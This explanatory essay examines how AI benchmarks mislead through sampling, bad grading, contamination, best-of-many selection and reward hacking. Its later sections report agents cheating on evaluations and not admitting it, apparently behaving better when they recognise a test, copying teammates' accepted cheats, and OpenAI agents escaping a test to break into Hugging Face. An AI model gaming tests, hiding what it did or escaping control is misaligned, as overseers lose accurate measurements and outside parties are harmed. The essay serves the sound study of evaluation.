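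*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on whole projects. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, with the brief and input files for each. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The freelancers spent a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on a project. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

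Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six of the projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed four, so the completion rates were too close to rank the systems. Evaluators also compared the agents' work in pairs, which did allow a ranking. The ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, on a scale that puts the freelancers at 1,000.

Scores on both tests have since risen. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported a GDPval score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the freelance projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

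| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Graded tasks | 220, from 44 occupations | 240, from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard | As good as the professional's work or better | As good or better, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

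Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. If its projects were a random sample of this kind of freelance work, Fable 5's true rate would probably lie between 12% and 21%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% came from only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished.

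*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks newer models on GDPval's tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was first in November 2026 with a rating of 1866, but two other models were within ten points and each rating had a margin of error of about 26. The benchmark compares models only with one another, so its ratings don't show how often a model matches a professional.

### 85% on one test and 6% on the other

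GPT-5.5's two scores can both be right, mainly because the tests sample different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The freelance projects in their own test are largely design, architecture, video, audio and 3D modelling. Suppose a model does acceptable work on 85% of written tasks and 2% of visual projects. It would score 85% on a test of only written tasks, and about 6% on a test with 5% written tasks and 95% visual projects. These numbers are invented, but the first models to complete any of the freelance projects did succeed mostly at report writing, data visualisation, image generation and simple audio work.

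A freelance project also has more ways to fail. It may need several files that agree with one another, and one unusable file can make the whole project fail. In the first round, the most common fault was poor quality, which affected 46% of the AI deliverables. 36% were incomplete, 18% included corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent, such as showing a house that looked different from one view to the next.

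Project length seems to matter less. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional needed. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, which is the pattern that METR's time horizon relies on.

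GDPval's prompts include a good deal of guidance on how to do the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. A tax adviser faces a similar situation when a client sends a folder of papers and asks how much tax they owe.

GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that needs conversation or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do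 a whole job. That seems right for tax advice, where part of the work is finding out what the client hasn't said.

A buyer also can't read either percentage as the share of working time she would save. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the saving for an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. A task took 404 minutes by hand and a review took 109. With GPT-5, which succeeded 39% of the time, the expected total was

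5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

where the 5 minutes are the model's own working time. The expert saved only 11%, even though the model worked 90 times as fast as she did. With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same times, the total would fall to about 175 minutes. The formula assumes that the review catches every bad product, and it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic one that gets through.

### Code that passes the tests

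GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from any one difference. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares two ways of grading the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. The model proposes a change to the code, known as a pull request or PR, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In real life, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the official code.

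METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which changes were written by people and which by AI.

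The models passed the automated tests in about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21% of all attempts. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though a maintainer had previously approved each one. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it to a little over 30% and leaves an average gap of 24 points between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate.

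That adjustment is fair, but 47 human changes are too few to measure the 68% precisely. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would be about 17 points at 54% and about 30 points at 80%. Even the smaller gap is too large to ignore, and METR found a gap in all three projects.

The opposite error, in which maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests, was rare. It occurred in only one of the 27 problems for which they reviewed failed changes.

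Some of the rejected changes solved the problem but were wordy or broke the project's style rules. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. A firm that buys a coding system may tolerate wordiness or poor style but not the other faults. METR points out that each model had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, while human developers usually revise their changes after comments. The result therefore measures what a user gets from the model without further help, which may be well below what the model could do.

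Better instructions may close part of the gap. FrontierCode uses the stricter standard, grading a change on whether a maintainer would merge it, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI told its September 2026 model to aim for "clean, mergeable code" on the benchmark's main set, and OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 53.3%. The page doesn't give a score without that instruction, so it's unclear how much it helped.

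In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks. Those tasks called for changes averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The staff reviewed four changes that had passed the tests and found none acceptable. With only four changes, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%.

In early 2025, METR's researchers were surprised to find that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Leading models could then solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The difference between passing tests and producing usable code may also help explain the slowdown. If many changes that pass the tests still need repair, developers can spend more time checking and fixing them than the model saved.

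A growing gap would matter more, because test scores would then exaggerate progress as well as ability. METR estimates that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, though with a standard error of 5.5 points. If only models that led the field at their release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Patients with a chatbot

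In all of these comparisons, a model works alone and an expert judges the product. But a patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant had to identify what condition might explain a medical scenario and decide what to do about it, for example whether to seek care. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios.

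The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, any source they liked. Bean and colleagues note that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Working on the scenarios alone, the three models identified the conditions far more often than participants who used them did. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that people who asked AI made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

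The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see where information was lost. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information themselves. A person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the decisive one, so the model answers a different question from the one in the scenario.

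Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has all the facts and never when it lacks the decisive one. If users mention that fact 70% of the time and follow right advice 70% of the time, the model's advice leads them to the right decision in

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 44%

of cases. Raising the model's own accuracy to 100% would add only five points. A model that asked good questions could gain much more, but an exam that supplies all the facts gives it no credit for doing so. MYCIN, the antibiotics program, had the same advantage in its evaluation, because a physician had written the summaries it worked from.

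Blaming the users is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models have medical knowledge, but not of the claim that they can advise the public, because drawing out a patient's story is part of a doctor's job. The control group makes the trial especially useful, since a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot wants to know whether it works better than what she would otherwise have used.

The trial had many participants but only ten scenarios, which is a weakness because performance on one medical case is a poor guide to performance on another. The participants also had to describe illnesses they had only read about. People who are really ill know where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions, but they may also be frightened or confused. According to Nature Asia, simulated conversations did not predict the problems that came up with real users, so a tester can't safely save money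 by having another program play the patient.

### Cost, ageing results and disputed standards

Realistic tests take a lot of expert time. To score one model on GDPval's 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts from the model at each task and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons at more than an hour each, or about a year of one person's working time. The Remote Labor Index takes less time to grade, because evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average to spot the faults in early models' work, but three of them still had to judge every project.

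The expense keeps samples small. GDPval's graded set has five tasks for each occupation, and a model that did well on all five accounting tasks could still fail on up to 45% of such tasks. Tests of written work can be much larger. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text tasks. They found that AI had improved broadly and steadily, with few sudden jumps.

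An AI judge would cut the cost, but the Center for AI Safety found its own judge unreliable on new models. The Center adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of four earlier models' projects, the same share as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how this can happen. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking one from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for choosing between two systems but not for deciding whether either is competent.

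The same problem could affect any correction based on old models, for example if a buyer assumed from METR's results that maintainers would accept about half of whatever passes the tests. Even models of the same period don't all fit one correction, since METR found that GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

Human judges also disagree about what counts as acceptable. Two GDPval graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once merged. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but when nearly all the work is bad, evaluators agree most of the time even if they disagree about the rest. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The high figure therefore doesn't show that evaluators would agree about which projects deserve to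 pass, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes harder to judge.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Oxford trial appeared in February 2026 but tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, which came out in 2024. The newest model in METR's study was about six months old when the study came out. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this delay by testing new models as they appear, but its testers have changed the set-up. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI agent to criticise its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better tools and larger budgets, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

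## Audits of systems tuned to a test

A published score also depends on how much a developer prepared for that test. Armstrong's school principal only had to predict the inspector's questions. AI developers can train a system on the test questions or on similar tasks, or try many versions and publish the best score. A system can also earn credit without doing the task, sometimes without anyone intending it.

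### Training on the questions

Contamination means that the test questions are no longer independent of the system, so the ones in the sample become easier for it than the ones outside. Suppose a system has memorised a share c of the test and gets a share p of new questions right. It then scores

c + (1 − c)p.

A system that gets 72% of new questions right and has memorised 29% of the test scores about 80%.

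To measure the difference, a tester can write new questions that are just as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People at Scale AI wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. The researchers dropped problems that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality check. From the rest, they chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called this set GSM1k. Matching the size of the answers avoids the fault that Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic, where the new problems used larger numbers.

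The new problems matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Chance explains little of that drop, since a score of 80% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, whatever its size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The rank correlation was 0.6, so memorising was probably only part of the reason.

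The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models themselves were good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

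If a model gets 95% of new questions right and has memorised half of the test, it scores 97.5% on the test, and a tester could easily miss a difference of 2.5 points. A small drop on new questions therefore shows that the old score was roughly right, but not that the model had never seen the test questions.

Developers try to prevent contamination by removing training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased questions get past such filters. Datasets derived from a benchmark can also pass on its contents without repeating any question exactly.

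### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks had both contamination and bad grading. The original 2023 SWE-bench takes its problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model's change must pass two sets of automated tests that the model can't see. One set checks that the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible because the tests required things that the issue report never mentioned. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems, and developers widely adopted them.

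By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

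In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem report never used, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests covered more than the report did. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the task described one of them but tested all three. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

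The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Across the whole benchmark, the audit shows that at least 82 of 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. Choosing tasks that o3 often failed also made OpenAI unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. METR's comparison with project maintainers suggests that many tests were too lenient, since the maintainers rejected a large share of the changes that had passed.

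Overly strict tests lower the score of a system that does the work properly. OpenAI checked separately for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

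OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell how many points contamination added. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. In one of them, the tests required an option that the report didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which release had introduced it. Some of the other passes may have been good guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of these tasks too.

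Contamination inflates a model's score more when the grading is bad. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests that require a name the task doesn't state, and two models can each fix 90% of the faults. One has never seen the tasks and passes 72 of them, which is 90% of the 80 fair ones. The other remembers the required names and passes 90. The two would do equally well on a firm's own code, but a firm that compared their scores would think the second was much better.

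### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI had found some contamination in that benchmark too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

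On the new benchmark, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also separately reviewed each task. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives more details about the tasks.

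| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500, all in Python | 731 public tasks in four programming languages |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Tasks that people reviewed | 138 that o3 did not reliably solve | 286 that a filter had flagged |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
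| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | About 30% |

As before, many of the faults were tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out what the tests required. This time OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in about three quarters of cases, so the total of roughly 30% is more reliable than the breakdown.

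The top score of 80.3% represents about 587 tasks, so the roughly 30% of tasks judged broken cannot all be impossible to pass. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Depending on the count, at least 8 or 14 points of the top score came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. A model can pass a broken task by guessing what the tests check for, by submitting an incomplete fix to a lenient test, or by already knowing the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records.

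But broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. The first score of 23.3% represents about 170 tasks. Even if all of those were sound and the later model passed all 249 broken tasks, it must also have passed at least 338 sound ones, about twice the original 170. Some of that improvement on sound tasks could have come from contamination.

### Practising the format

A developer can tune a system to a test without using any of the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of practices that use knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, which they call training on the test task. For example, a developer who knows that buyers look at MMLU scores can include many other multiple-choice exam questions in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination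 and do not consider it malpractice.

If a system has practised a test's format but not seen its questions, its score is still a fair estimate of how it would do on more questions of the same type. The score is less reliable for predicting how the system would do on work in another form, or for comparing systems that have had different amounts of practice. An AI tax adviser that has practised on thousands of four-option questions may outscore a rival that knows just as much tax law but has practised less.

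Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice on the task before testing it. Before this practice, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Afterward, old and new models followed the same curve, so much of what looked like progress between generations was familiarity with the task. Accuracy also began to rise in much smaller models after practice, which changes the picture of "emergence", the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size.

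*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applied the same idea to models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to improve their reasoning. Tested directly, these models scored 27 points higher on average than the base models they came from. The researchers then made all the models familiar with the task through a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers. Almost all of the gap disappeared, and the base model beat some of the fine-tuned ones. Some gains survived in models that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model.

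The original 27-point gain may still be useful despite these comparisons, because a buyer who uses the base model without extra training gets its low score. But if a developer advertises the gain as better reasoning, the buyer will expect improvement on every kind of problem, and the evidence suggests she would mostly see it on problems like those in the test.

### Publishing the best of many scores

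Suppose a company builds 20 versions of its tax adviser. Each would get 90% of all tax questions right, but they make different mistakes, so their scores on a 200-question exam vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or close to 94%. If the company sells the top-scoring version, it can truthfully publish that score, even though the version is no better than the other 19.

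The company reported the highest of 20 scores, but the calculation in the sampling theorem applies to one score chosen in advance. The inference therefore fails even if the questions are random and the system has never seen them. The tester can correct for this if she knows how many versions the company tested. If she accepts a 5% risk of error overall, she divides it by 20 and uses 0.25% for each version. The lower limit for a score of 94% on 200 questions then falls from 0.89 to about 0.86. She cannot make this correction if the company keeps the other 19 scores secret.

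*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models and ten from Google over three months. They found none from academic laboratories.

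To see how much a second attempt could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly ±20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 or 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points above its true level. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, which suggests only a tiny gain in quality. On a crowded leaderboard, however, that lead can move a model up several places.

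Real versions also differ in quality, and it is sensible for a developer to choose the best one. The 38-point gap between the two larger models may reflect a real difference as well as luck. A new round of votes on the chosen version would separate the real difference from the luck, because only a real advantage would remain.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and their experiment with identical copies is easy to check regardless of anyone's motives.

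The private versions also benefited the companies that entered them by collecting requests from the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure how useful this data was, the researchers trained models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising its share from none to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This training on the test task did little for the models' performance on other tasks.

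The version of Llama 4 that ranked high on the leaderboard was an experimental chat model that differed from the one Meta released. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that a listed version was the one the public could use. When the two differ, even a perfectly accurate rating does not describe the model a buyer would get.

### Credit without the task

With the other forms of tuning, a system still does the task, even if it was well prepared for it. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer, can sometimes get credit without doing the task, such as by finding the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it breaks the condition that the grader can tell good answers from bad. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that leading models do this spontaneously, without having been tuned to the benchmark.

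It can change a score enormously. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
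| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the task properly, which is what a user wants to know. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

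*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives a similar comparison for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the tasks without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the honest rate. The average share of tasks the models could have solved honestly must lie between 26.1% and 41.5%. Excluding the dishonest passes from the total would give 26.1/84.6, or about 31%.

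With the strictest warning against cheating, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more than they had without the warning. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had found far less cheating, including one by NIST, cited by Kouremetis, that found it in only 0.3% of its logs. A tester therefore can't take a correction from one audit and apply it to other models or another set-up.

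The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, each based on 475 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which stood out in METR's tests, had the second-highest rate, 12.6%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that these rates count attempts, and that staff read the records to make sure no successful cheating has raised a published score. Asking the models instead would not be enough, because they did not reliably admit what they had done.

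In the most serious case of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### The newest models

Some of the latest models cheat much less. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It ran each of them in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and calculated how often the agent cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further results and says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Here are some of the rates:

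| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The table compares developers more than it shows a trend over time. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Sol came out within a week of each other, and their rates differ by a factor of 17. Testing whether models are improving would require running the same 25 scenarios on several generations from one developer. AISI saw no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

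The rates are averages over scenarios, so they limit how often a model can have cheated in any one of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for the 25 scenarios add up to 20 percentage points, so it can't have cheated more than a fifth of the time in any single scenario. That is reassuring, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations that agents meet at work. Even if Gray Swan had chosen them at random, finding none in which the model usually cheats would be compatible with it usually cheating in up to 11% of situations.

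A low rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, reports adding one line to a scenario's instructions to say that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating then fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can often tell when it is in a test, a buyer cannot rely on its score to predict how it will behave with clients.

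peralice calls the research very tentative. It took only a couple of days, and the line was tested in a single, obviously artificial scenario. The same figures also contain some good news, because even without the added line Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 did. Some of the improvement may therefore be real and some of it may depend on recognising the test, and one experiment can't say how much of each.

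How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen no earlier work. A firm that plans to run a team of agents therefore can't rely on a cheating rate measured on agents working alone.

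### What practice can teach

A reasonable defence of tuning is that people also learn from practice, and nobody thinks less of them for it. A trainee who works through ten years of past tax papers learns some tax law. If the exam resembles the job, this practice is training for the job.

GSM1k provides some evidence that AI models tuned to a test can still have real ability. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems than on the old ones, but it still solved more than half of the new ones, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues found that even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems, so their old scores exaggerated a real ability. The researchers had no untuned copy of Phi-2 to compare, so they couldn't tell whether its ability came from material resembling the benchmark.

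With such a copy, a tester could measure how much of the practice carried over by dividing the gain on new work by the gain on the test. Suppose tuning raises an AI tax adviser's exam score from 70% to 94%, and raises the share of clients' questions it answers well from 70% to 76%. The gain with clients is 6 points against 24 on the exam, so a quarter of the gain has carried over. The system has become more useful, and the developer was right to train it, but a buyer who read the 94% as its accuracy with clients would expect mistakes on 6% of their questions, when the true figure is 24%.

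How much practice for a test helps a system with other work depends on what it practised. Multiplying random numbers prepares it to multiply other numbers, and in the 2026 reasoning experiments, learning from a stronger model gave some gains that remained when familiarity with the test no longer helped. Remembering the name of a function in one project's code does not help it elsewhere. Practice in finding the expected answer may even do harm if the system then looks for similar shortcuts in a client's accounts.

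## Trials of tests designed to resist tuning

Armstrong advised testers to vary their tests, keep them secret and change the rules without warning. Researchers have since tried new and secret questions, as well as other remedies such as giving every system the same practice. No single remedy guarantees all four conditions that sampling needs, so testers have to combine them.

### Questions newer than the system

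A system can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems for this reason. It reports signs of contamination in existing models, and of possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older benchmark on which some models did better than their general programming ability would suggest.

If every question has a date, a tester can also look for contamination directly. Suppose one model's training ended in January and another's in July. If the newer questions are harder, both models' scores should start to fall at the same date. If each model's scores drop only on questions published after its own training ended, memorising is the more likely reason.

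New questions don't remove the advantage of practice with the format, since next month's contest problems look much like last month's. They also have to be newer than the training data of every system tested, so testers need a constant supply. Being newer than the training data isn't enough if an agent can search the web, because somebody may have posted a solution the day before the test.

### Secret questions

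A tester who keeps her questions secret can use them more than once. But most commercial models run on the computers of their developers, who receive every question she asks. She has to trust the developers not to keep the questions or train on them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that secrecy made no clear difference to whether a benchmark was saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. They took the top five scores on each of 60 benchmarks and calculated

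S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, which Akhtar and colleagues counted as saturated. The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones had similar values, and the researchers concluded that benchmark designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

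Four private benchmarks are far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Saturation also doesn't measure tuning. If five systems learn tax law thoroughly and all score 98% on a secret exam, the exam is saturated, but the scores reflect real knowledge. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation can reflect real mastery. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that a secret test will keep separating the best models, but no reason to doubt that it prevents memorising. To test that directly, researchers could split one set of questions at random, publish half, and see whether scores on the public half rose above scores on the secret half over the years.

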